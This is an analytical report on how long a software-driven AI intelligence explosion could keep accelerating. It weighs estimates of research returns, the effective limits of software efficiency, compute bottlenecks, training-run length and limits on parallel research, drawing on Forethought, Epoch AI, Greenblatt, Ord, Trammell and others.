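Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that AI could be between 100 and 10 million times (2 to 7 orders of magnitude) more efficient than the brain at tasks such as coding and engineering. His range covers the efficiency of doing the work, not of learning how to do it, so it isn't a direct check on Forethought's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

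### Whether the range is too narrow

Forethought itself is sceptical of gains this large because they would far exceed any on record. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, but it found no gain much larger than that over any period.

The record is short, though. GPT-2 dates only from 2019, while 11 OOMs of training efficiency would take more than 20 years at the recent pace of about half an OOM a year. The steepest price falls that Chan and colleagues cite are almost 3 OOMs in a year, but those are for running models, not training them.

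Lukas Finnveden, who found the arithmetic error in the study's upper limit, also pointed out that the GPT-2 comparison measures the wrong kind of gain. Epoch AI measured how much less computation was needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas Forethought's limits concern how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of computation. There is probably less room for the first kind of gain, since even a modest model needs some training. To measure the second kind, one would train the best possible model with the computation used for GPT-2, then estimate how much the old methods would have needed to match it. Davidson agreed that the objection weakened the argument against distant limits and knew of no such measurement.

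Finnveden doubted that 14 OOMs was extreme for the limits of "arbitrarily powerful technology", since we have little to compare it with. Finnveden noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but conceded that this example was somewhat cherry-picked.

Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had produced. Davidson estimates that the brain still performs more operations per joule than the best chips. The brain is about 6 OOMs short of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. That is less than 14 OOMs, but Davidson noted that the difference is only about a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. The comparison suggests that evolution can stop many OOMs short of a physical limit. We can't infer from it how far short human learning is, because the energy an operation uses has little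 to do with how many operations it takes to learn something.

Davidson conceded a wider range, but how much that would change the duration depends on the initial returns. If returns fall linearly, another 6 OOMs of room for software to improve would add one OOM of accelerating progress when r0 is 1.2, but more than four when r0 is 3.6.

### Davidson and Greenblatt on the decline

Davidson and Greenblatt compared their estimates of r in an online exchange in early 2025. Davidson already used the linear rule and the starting value of 1.7 that appear in the August 2025 study. He first calculated that r would fall by 1.02 by 2030, based on six OOMs, and then settled on a fall of about 0.5. The study gets 0.5 from three OOMs, which better fits the rate of one OOM every two years used in both versions. A fall of 1.02 would have put r0 at about 0.7, too low for any acceleration.

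Greenblatt tentatively expected returns (r) to fall more slowly than a straight line at first and then more sharply near the limits, partly because of how semiconductors have improved. When Davidson asked to hear more, Greenblatt had little to add except that the question seemed worth investigating.

The disagreement greatly affects how long progress accelerates. With a linear fall, an r0 of 1.2 and limits 11 OOMs away, progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs. If returns follow the late-fall curve from the earlier comparison, r0 is also higher, close to 1.7, because returns barely fall before AI takes over the research. Progress then accelerates for almost 9 OOMs.

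Davidson has since come to suspect that the linear rule is wrong in the opposite direction. In the discussion that followed the August 2025 study, Davidson considered a case in which r starts at 4 and the limits are 15 OOMs away. The linear rule keeps r above 1 for the first 11 OOMs. Davidson thought there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 after only a few OOMs, and concluded that the model was too aggressive in such cases. To fall to 1 after three OOMs, r would have to lose three-quarters of its value in the first fifth of the distance to the limits.

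Davidson mainly argued that high returns today are not strong evidence of high returns many orders of magnitude later. Davidson also mentioned that computing power might become a bottleneck as research labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. But in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson sees a good chance that this bottleneck slows an explosion only in its late stages, which would point to returns falling later.

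snewman, a software engineer who writes about AI, gave another reason to expect an early fall in a 2023 discussion. Text written by humans becomes less useful as training data once AI reaches human level, and there is no working example of a much greater intelligence to show that it is achievable. If so, returns could drop at about the time AI takes over the research, whatever the distance to the ultimate limits. AI systems can now learn from automatically checked problems as well as from human text, which weakens the point about data in fields such as mathematics and programming. It is less clear how much this helps where results are slow or expensive to check, as they are for many AI experiments.

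### What chips and other fields suggest

Semiconductors are the best-documented case of a technology that improved by many OOMs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 43 years, density doubled about 21 times, or 6.5 OOMs, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a similar r for the amount of computation a dollar buys.

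Returns averaged 5 over four decades, so they can stay high through a great deal of progress, but the average doesn't show how they changed along the way. To work that out, we also need to know how far chips are from their limits. Forethought estimates that energy efficiency can improve by about 2 more orders of magnitude with the current kind of chip, and by about 6.5 before it reaches Landauer's limit. If density is a fair stand-in for energy efficiency, then by 1971's starting point, chips have made about three-quarters of the improvement possible with the current kind, measured in orders of magnitude, and about half of the improvement possible before Landauer's limit.

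A linear fall in r is compatible with either figure. For r to have averaged 5, it could have fallen from about 7 to 3.5 on the way to Landauer's limit, or from about 9 to a little over 2 on the way to the limits of current chips. A late fall, with r close to 5 for most of the period, would produce the same 18-fold increase in researchers. The total increase therefore cannot show whether the fall was linear or late, though a year-by-year record of effort and progress might.

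The recent slowdown in chip progress is more informative. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, progress has already stalled on some measures of chip performance and is close to fundamental physical limits on others. This looks like the late drop that Greenblatt describes if measured against the limits of current chips, but it comes about halfway to Landauer's limit.

Davidson told Greenblatt that semiconductors are a hard case because we don't know how far they are from their limits, but guessed that Greenblatt was right if we measure against Landauer's limit. The slowdown in semiconductor progress is evidence against Greenblatt's view, because if progress stalls now, returns will have collapsed more than 6 orders of magnitude short of the physical limit.

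Landauer's limit is also the closer parallel to the software estimate, because the range of 6 to 16 OOMs includes gains from entirely different learning algorithms, not just better versions of today's neural networks. If software behaves like chips, returns could stay high until researchers exhaust the current approach and then fall sharply, even with many OOMs left before the ultimate limits. Acceleration would then last about as long as the current approach does, unless the AI researchers found a new one in time.

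Other fields offer little evidence about how returns fall as a technology improves. Forethought notes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and infers that software may come to resemble them as it matures. This would be a good argument if those fields had once had high returns and then lost them, but the low figures mostly come from fields that have improved by very few OOMs. US productivity, with an r of about 0.27, grew only about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014, or 0.4 OOMs. That r measures how hard progress was over a small range, so it doesn't show how returns change over ten OOMs.

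Semiconductors are also a biased example in the other direction, because a technology can improve by six or more OOMs under human researchers only if its returns stay fairly high. Davidson points out that ten OOMs would exceed the total efficiency gains in many areas of technology and be comparable to those in computing hardware. A long acceleration therefore requires software to match the best case on record without the growing supply of equipment that chip researchers had.

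### How many orders of magnitude they expected

Davidson and Greenblatt have both estimated how far a software explosion would go, but they define "software-only singularity" differently. Greenblatt and Mallen use the term for a software explosion in which growth keeps speeding up. When Greenblatt gives a probability for one, he also requires it to raise effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend (2.7 OOMs, or about five years of algorithmic progress). In the early-2025 exchange, Davidson used the term to mean only that r exceeds 1 when AI takes over the research, and added that the explosion might not last long even then.

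| Date | Whose estimate | Chance of acceleration | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Davidson | 65% | 2 to 3 OOMs, if it happens |
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt | 50%, then about 60% | More than 2.7 OOMs above trend |
| March 2025 | Davidson and colleagues | About 50% | About 3 OOMs in one scenario, 6 or more in another |
| August 2025 | Forethought | About 60% | 1.8 OOMs with median inputs |

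The 2023 figures come from Davidson's report, which snewman quotes, on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. At one point, Davidson guessed that r would start at about 3 and put the chance of acceleration at 85%, then lowered that chance to 65% because of other considerations. If r starts at 3 and limits are 11 OOMs away, a linear fall would keep progress accelerating for more than 7 OOMs. A guess of 2 to 3 OOMs therefore implies much nearer limits, a much earlier fall or lower initial returns. That guess fits Davidson's later doubts about the linear rule better than it fits the rule itself.

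Greenblatt's estimate rose from 50% to about 60% during the exchange. Davidson's argument that returns might fall linearly lowered it, but the argument that better training also produces more capable researchers raised it by more.

Whether the August 2025 simulation agrees with Greenblatt's 60% depends on which gains count towards the 500-fold total. Progress keeps accelerating for at least 3 orders of magnitude in 42% of runs. If gains from the initial speed-up and from the slowdown after the peak also count, the closest result is the 57% of runs in which software delivers three years' worth of progress within a year. That is close to Greenblatt's figure, even though Greenblatt expects returns to stay high for longer.

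The March 2025 scenarios differ widely, and Davidson and colleagues consider both fairly plausible. In one, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 OOMs, and superintelligence arrives only after chips become better and more numerous. In the other, software improves by 6 OOMs or more within months, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in chip design and manufacturing. If limits are 12 OOMs away and returns fall linearly, acceleration would last 3 OOMs with an r0 of 1.33 and 6 OOMs with an r0 of 2. Both values are well within the range that the historical evidence allows.

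## Whether fixed computing power ends the acceleration early

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so research needs computing power as well as thinking. In a software-driven explosion, the research workforce could grow a millionfold while the number of chips stays the same, leaving each researcher with a millionth as much compute for experiments. If an idea is worth little until someone has tested it, most of the extra researchers would add almost nothing, and returns would fall quickly even if software were still far from its effective limits.

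### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

The Monte Carlo simulation combined labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

research effort = L^α × K^(1−α)

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both relative to their starting levels, and α is the weight on labour. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by ten, however much labour there already is. Labour can always replace compute at the same proportional rate.

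The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function adds a parameter, ρ (rho), for how well one input can replace the other:

research effort = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, labour and compute are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). This elasticity is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and below 1 for complements.

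Even a slightly negative ρ caps research effort. Suppose ρ is −0.2, α is 0.5 and compute stays at its starting level, so K is 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and the sum in brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. Research effort is that sum raised to the power of 1/ρ, which is −5. Since 0.5^(−5) is 32, no amount of labour can raise research effort more than 32-fold.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.43 |
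|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.0 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 times | 5.0 times |

This is why a ρ of −0.2, with equal weights on labour and compute, caps the pace of progress at 32 times today's. The cap is lower if compute matters more, falling to about 8 times with the two-thirds weight on compute from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. It also falls to 8 times with equal weights if λ is 0.6 and applies to labour and compute together, because the pace then rises more slowly than research effort.

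### How r sinks towards zero

The returns to research depend on how much an extra doubling of labour adds. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it always adds α doublings of research effort. In the CES case, it adds:

α × L^ρ ÷ [α × L^ρ + (1−α)]

Multiplying this by λ/β gives r. With equal weights, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r starts at 1.2 in both cases. It stays at 1.2 under Cobb-Douglas, but with ρ = −0.2 it falls to about 0.7 once labour has grown a hundredfold and to 0.14 after a millionfold increase. Eventually extra labour makes no difference, and each doubling of software takes 19% longer than the last because improvements keep getting harder to find.

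In this example, r reaches 1 after only a 5.4-fold increase in labour, or about two and a half doublings of software. The "early fall" curve, used earlier to compare shapes of decline, ended the acceleration at almost exactly the same point for the same initial returns.

The next table applies the formula one doubling at a time, with λ at 0.6 and an eightfold initial speed-up. It leaves out effective limits, so r falls only because compute is fixed. The last column shows how many years the progress would have taken at the old overall rate.

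| r0 | ρ | Gain in S while progress accelerates | How long progress accelerates | Peak pace relative to the start | Years of progress in the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 5 times | 4 weeks | 1.04 times | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | −0.43 | 2 times | 2 weeks | 1.02 times | 1.9 |
| 2.4 | −0.2 | 800 times | 2.6 months | 1.7 times | 4.2 |
| 2.4 | −0.43 | 22 times | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 3.0 |

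Under the linear rule with an r0 of 2.4, the pace of progress rose 55-fold, and about ten years of progress happened in one year. With complementarity this strong, nearly all of that rise disappears, though the initial jump still leads to several years of progress.

Even these figures may be generous, because they assume that labour and compute matter equally at the moment of full automation. Suppose they instead matter equally today, with human researchers, and automation then increases labour 900-fold. With ρ at −0.2, research effort would immediately jump about tenfold, and could then only triple before reaching the cap. The returns would already be about 0.5, so progress would never accelerate after the jump.

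### The argument for less than one order of magnitude

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that the explosion would be short because research needs experimental data as well as cognitive effort. If the two are complements, software progress can accelerate only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Further acceleration would then require the physical work of obtaining more chips.

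Erdil and Barnett take their value of σ from manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of −0.43. Erdil and Barnett conclude that complementarity this strong would end an explosion after less than one order of magnitude of efficiency gains.

The CES formula supports that conclusion if an OOM means a tenfold gain in training efficiency, which is worth about a hundredfold gain in S. With equal weights and ρ at −0.43, progress accelerates until S has grown 22-fold if r0 is 2.4, or about 70-fold if r0 is 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. Both gains are smaller than one OOM of training efficiency.

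The argument is weak where it applies evidence from factories to AI research. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and can't rule out that it is 1 or higher. They also point out that, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether labour could replace them.

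They also point out that better programming tools had already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. That observation dates from early 2025, before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies. It also concerns how research tasks depend on one another rather than how labour and compute combine.

### Twenty-seven observations from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it will increase its compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, so the size of that increase gives σ.

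The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

In the baseline version, all units of research compute are equally useful. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. As computing got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of their research costs rose.

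The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, so progress depends on how many experiments near the scale of a leading model a company can afford, rather than how many calculations. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute. In this version, the same shift suggests that compute and researchers are complements, because people spend relatively more on something that has become more expensive when they can't easily replace it. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

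| Sample or method | Observations | σ, any compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions have opposite implications for duration. If σ is 2.58, labour becomes more important as it grows, and r in the worked example rises from 1.2 towards 2.4. If σ is zero, r falls to zero as soon as experiments become the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, acceleration can continue without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software advances, a condition they consider fairly implausible. A temporary acceleration is still possible, as the table of durations shows.

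Whitfill and Wu describe the estimates as qualitatively similar across their checks, but the 0.89 in the last row moves the baseline version to the other side of the threshold. That figure came out of an objection, raised in the online discussion of their work, that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the price of renting chips. One of the two agreed and recalculated σ on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. The standard error is 0.10, so the result is compatible with Cobb-Douglas. The point estimate implies a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a cap of about 300 times.

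The frontier version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so they effectively assumed that this number never changed. They warn that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain this version's close fit to the data.

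*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from how each source defines an experiment. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody has the data to check that.

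Even if all 27 observations were accurate, they would contain little information, because wages, chip prices and the size of training runs mostly followed steady trends and so moved together. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive in a paper that both Whitfill and Wu contributed to.

### Davidson's replies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published before Whitfill and Wu's similarly named paper, Forethought's Davidson answered the bottleneck argument. One reply is that AI researchers could learn from small experiments. A fixed stock of chips can run a great many of these, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs.

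If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both research inputs double and neither becomes a bottleneck. The value of ρ then doesn't matter, and r in the worked example is λ/β, or 2.4, instead of 1.2. When Whitfill and Wu's paper was discussed online, one of them thought it pretty reasonable to assume that the same algorithmic progress helps both inputs. Some commenters doubted that the two kinds of efficiency would improve at the same rate, because experiments may mostly use compute to train models, whereas AI researchers mostly use it to run trained ones. If labour and compute are complements, the kind of efficiency that improves more slowly limits how fast research can go.

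This reply also fails if experiments must match the scale of the leading models. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but companies use the same improvements to train more capable models, which need bigger experiments. A company could avoid this by holding its models' capability fixed for a while, training them with less and less compute, and making them more capable later.

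History gives Davidson some support. The number of frontier-scale experiments that companies could run each year hardly rose, even while their compute was growing. If software progress depended only on those experiments, it should have slowed as improvements got harder to find. It didn't, so researchers must have been getting more from each experiment or learning from smaller ones.

But some algorithms only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They also describe an extreme case:

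capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only while their quality, A, is below training compute, T. Once A reaches T, further improvements have no effect until the company gets more chips. Small experiments wouldn't help, because the company would lack the compute to use new algorithms, not to find them.

Davidson also argues that more capable researchers would choose better experiments. The CES calculation treats AI labour as more copies of the same researcher, but a better researcher could design a more informative test or abandon a failing one early. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asked AI researchers how much faster algorithmic progress would be with the research taste of the best humans instead of the median researcher. The central estimate was 3.7 times. If all of that came from learning more per experiment, it would have the same effect as 3.7 times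 as much compute, and a 32-fold cap would rise to almost 120-fold. A long acceleration would require taste to keep improving far beyond the human range, and there is very little data on whether it would.

Davidson's remaining objection is that economists measured ρ over a much narrower range than an explosion would cover, since the amount of labour per machine in factories doesn't change by a factor of a million. The range matters because different values of ρ have almost the same effect for small changes in labour. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 41% under Cobb-Douglas, by 40% with ρ at −0.2 and by 38% with ρ at −0.43. Increasing labour a millionfold multiplies research effort by 1,000, 24 and 5 respectively.

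The objection weakens the case for a short explosion, but it weakens the case for Cobb-Douglas just as much, since nobody has tested Cobb-Douglas over a millionfold range either. The data from AI companies are also limited because compute per employee was rising, whereas in an explosion compute per researcher would collapse. One of the two researchers behind the Whitfill and Wu paper suggested that σ could start above 1 and later fall below it, so that progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

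Better measurements would therefore need large changes in labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill proposed, but using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. Such trials could vary labour by factors of hundreds or thousands. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate the weights on labour and compute, but a doubling is too small a change to reveal much about ρ.

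### What changes when compute grows

All these caps rise if companies add chips. Once labour is abundant and compute is the bottleneck, research effort grows in proportion to compute. Software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of compute, or 2.4 times in the worked example. If compute for experiments doubled every nine months, software progress would settle at a steady pace of one doubling about every four months, slightly slower than the doubling every three months assumed before automation.

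Progress could accelerate again if better AI made compute grow faster. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips make the next models more capable. AI can also help design the chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such loops add together. For acceleration to sustain itself, the strength of the software loop, which plays the role of r, plus the strength of the loops that run through spending on compute and data must exceed 1. A software loop of 0.7 could not sustain acceleration alone, but it could be part of a lasting acceleration if the other loops contributed 0.4.

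*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general version of this model. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, so better software can speed up work on hardware and vice versa. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

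In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Like the blow-up under constant returns, this result is better read as a sign of continued acceleration than as a forecast.

Six years is long compared with the months that software-only models often give, but it describes a process in which hardware and the rest of the economy also grow. A software explosion that stalled after a few weeks because the number of chips was fixed could therefore be followed by a slower acceleration lasting years. That depends on how quickly companies can build data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. It also depends on automation outside software. Davidson and colleagues find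 that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

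## Limits on parallel work and on the speed of each round

More chips would let AI researchers run more experiments at once, but would not make each experiment finish sooner or stop a million researchers from duplicating each other's work. The simple growth law leaves out both problems because it assumes that software improves continuously and that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Theoretical work from 2026 drops these assumptions.

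### Acceleration without a blow-up

Ord starts from a more general equation, in which the speed of improvement can be any function of AI capability, A:

dA/dt = f(A)

The growth law is the special case in which f(A) is A raised to a power. Ord calls that power r, but it equals 1 + λ − β, whereas r here is λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, Ord's exponent is 1.35 and r is 2.4. Chan and colleagues' estimates give about 1.39 on either definition, but only because their β is almost exactly 1.

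Under a power law, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this isn't true in general, using the equation:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A. It rises without limit as A grows, so progress accelerates forever, but it rises slowly. Suppose A starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100. It then squares every year, reaching 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. The growth rate doubles every year, but A remains finite at every date. With constant returns above 1, each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

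A log A corresponds to research returns (r) that keep falling towards 1 without reaching it. Ord's example is a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Any duplication of work or increase in the difficulty of research could easily break this pattern, so Ord considers the case narrow.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless we already know the form of the equation. Suppose a company's software improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, software would improve about 310-fold in a year and about 80 million-fold in two years, still without a blow-up. The uncertainty about a blow-up matters less for duration than it might seem, because r must fall below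 1 before software reaches its effective limits, whatever the equation would do beyond them.

### Improvement in rounds

Ord's more important change is to treat improvement as a series of rounds. AI systems benefit from an idea only after researchers have found it, tested it and built it into a new version. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and let ΔA_n be the amount that round adds to A. Ord proves that A blows up if and only if:

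ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if two conditions both hold. The rounds must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The gains may shrink from round to round, but their total must still grow without limit.

Suppose that every round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and after six rounds, or 18 months, it is about 10 trillion. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of rounds. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after three months.

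Now suppose that the first round takes three months, each later round takes half as long as the last, and every round adds just 1. Infinitely many rounds then fit into six months, so the level becomes infinite at that point. But 15 seconds earlier, after 20 rounds, it is only 21. If no round could take less than a day, there would be no blow-up, and the level after 18 months would be about 370, compared with 10 trillion in the example with fixed rounds. Whether a process blows up in theory is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves in practice.

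The length of a round also differs from software's doubling time, because one round can bring many doublings. Under the linear decline in returns, with initial returns of 2.4, software doubled every five hours at the peak. If a round took at least a week, each round would have to improve software more than ten-billion-fold to keep up that pace. With initial returns of 1.2, the shortest doubling took nine days, a pace that week-long rounds could easily match. A minimum round length therefore rules out the most extreme explosions but hardly affects the mild ones.

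### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to develop.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. While humans do the research, software grows exponentially. The growth rate rises only in the next phase, as AI takes over and rounds get shorter. Once rounds reach their minimum length, software grows at a fast but steady exponential rate, provided each round still multiplies it by the same factor. Growth finally slows as software approaches a ceiling.

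The next table shows how the minimum round length would affect each phase. It assumes that every round doubles S, that the first takes three months and that each later one is 10% shorter until rounds reach the minimum. It also assumes that the limits are 88 doublings away, as in the earlier calculations, and that growth stays steady until software reaches them. These inputs are arbitrary, and the results were calculated for this report rather than taken from Ord.

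| Shortest possible round | How long progress accelerates | Doublings during the acceleration | Peak pace relative to the start | Time from the peak to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 21 months | 11 | 3 times | 77 months |
| One week | 28 months | 25 | 13 times | 14 months |
| One day | 30 months | 43 | 91 times | 6 weeks |

Reducing the minimum length of a round from a week to a day lengthens the acceleration by only two months, because the additional rounds are so brief. It also shortens the steady phase from over a year to six weeks. With a minimum of one month, seven-eighths of the improvement in software comes after progress has stopped accelerating.

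### Training runs that take months

Training a new model from scratch is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds. In March 2025, training a leading model took about three months. If every round required a run that long, even extremely fast AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for their successors to finish training.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, reply that companies could use some of the gains in training efficiency to make training faster. If AI researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. AI researchers could also concentrate on improvements that don't need a long training run, such as better prompts, scaffolding and brief fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an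 explosion rather than prevent it, but they describe the question as open.

Efficiency gains used to shorten training cannot also make the model more capable. Cutting a 100-day run to one day through efficiency alone would use up two orders of magnitude of training efficiency, and cutting it to an hour would use up 3.4. Forethought's middle estimate of the total available is 11 orders of magnitude.

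Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer if training runs get shorter as the rest of research speeds up. This fits the small effect of retraining in the later simulation.

The other estimate comes from simple spreadsheet models in which full automation arrives suddenly, when a training run still takes 100 days. Half the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. The explosion takes 16 months instead of five in one case, 4.6 months instead of 1.3 in the fastest case, and 27 months instead of eight in the slowest. If training runs take 30 days when automation arrives, the five-month explosion takes ten months instead of 16.

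The two estimates differ mainly because they start with training runs of different lengths. Companies would already have shortened their runs by the time AI took over the research if the transition were gradual, but would still have to shorten them if it were sudden. Davidson therefore considers an explosion lasting less than ten months unlikely unless runs are already down to about a month, or improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large. The spreadsheet models leave those improvements out.

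The 20% figure also depends on Davidson's assumption that halving the computation in a training run halves its length. He warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies cannot spread training across enough chips. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely.

### How many researchers can work at once

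Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can absorb only a limited amount of effort at a time, because some work has to wait for earlier results and because researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and combine their results.

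Standard growth models include diminishing returns to extra researchers by setting λ below 1. But in those models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is an attempt to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

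Trammell's alternative is to limit useful effort to whichever is scarcer:

effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelisation technology)

Parallelisation technology means the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining work, such as software that manages a team of AI agents. It sets a ceiling on useful effort, and raising that ceiling is itself a research problem. Unlike the caps in the earlier discussion of computing power, this ceiling doesn't rise when companies add chips, because research inputs already include chips.

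The effect of automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly, but faster than steady growth requires, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without starting a lasting acceleration.

Historical estimates of r can't distinguish between these cases. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than an inability to use them. If so, most past research took place below the ceiling, and we can learn little from it about how quickly the ceiling rises. An r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

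Trammell gives no figure for the delay, but we can estimate it roughly from the growth law. Suppose research reaches the ceiling as soon as AI takes over, and the ceiling then doubles c times for every doubling of software. The usable workforce also doubles c times instead of once, which multiplies r by c. The next table assumes constant returns of 2.4 before this adjustment, a parallel-labour exponent of 0.3 and a first doubling time of 11 days.

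| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of software (c) | Resulting r | Time to a millionfold gain in S | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 4.2 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 months | 22 months |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 11 months | never |
| 0 | 0 | 19 months | never |

A ceiling that rises half as fast as software delays the blow-up by a year and a half but delays a millionfold gain by only about three months. Even if the ceiling never rises, the millionfold gain takes only 19 months. The effect is this small because changing the number of researchers has little effect on the pace when the exponent is 0.3. The ceiling would matter much more with an exponent closer to 1.

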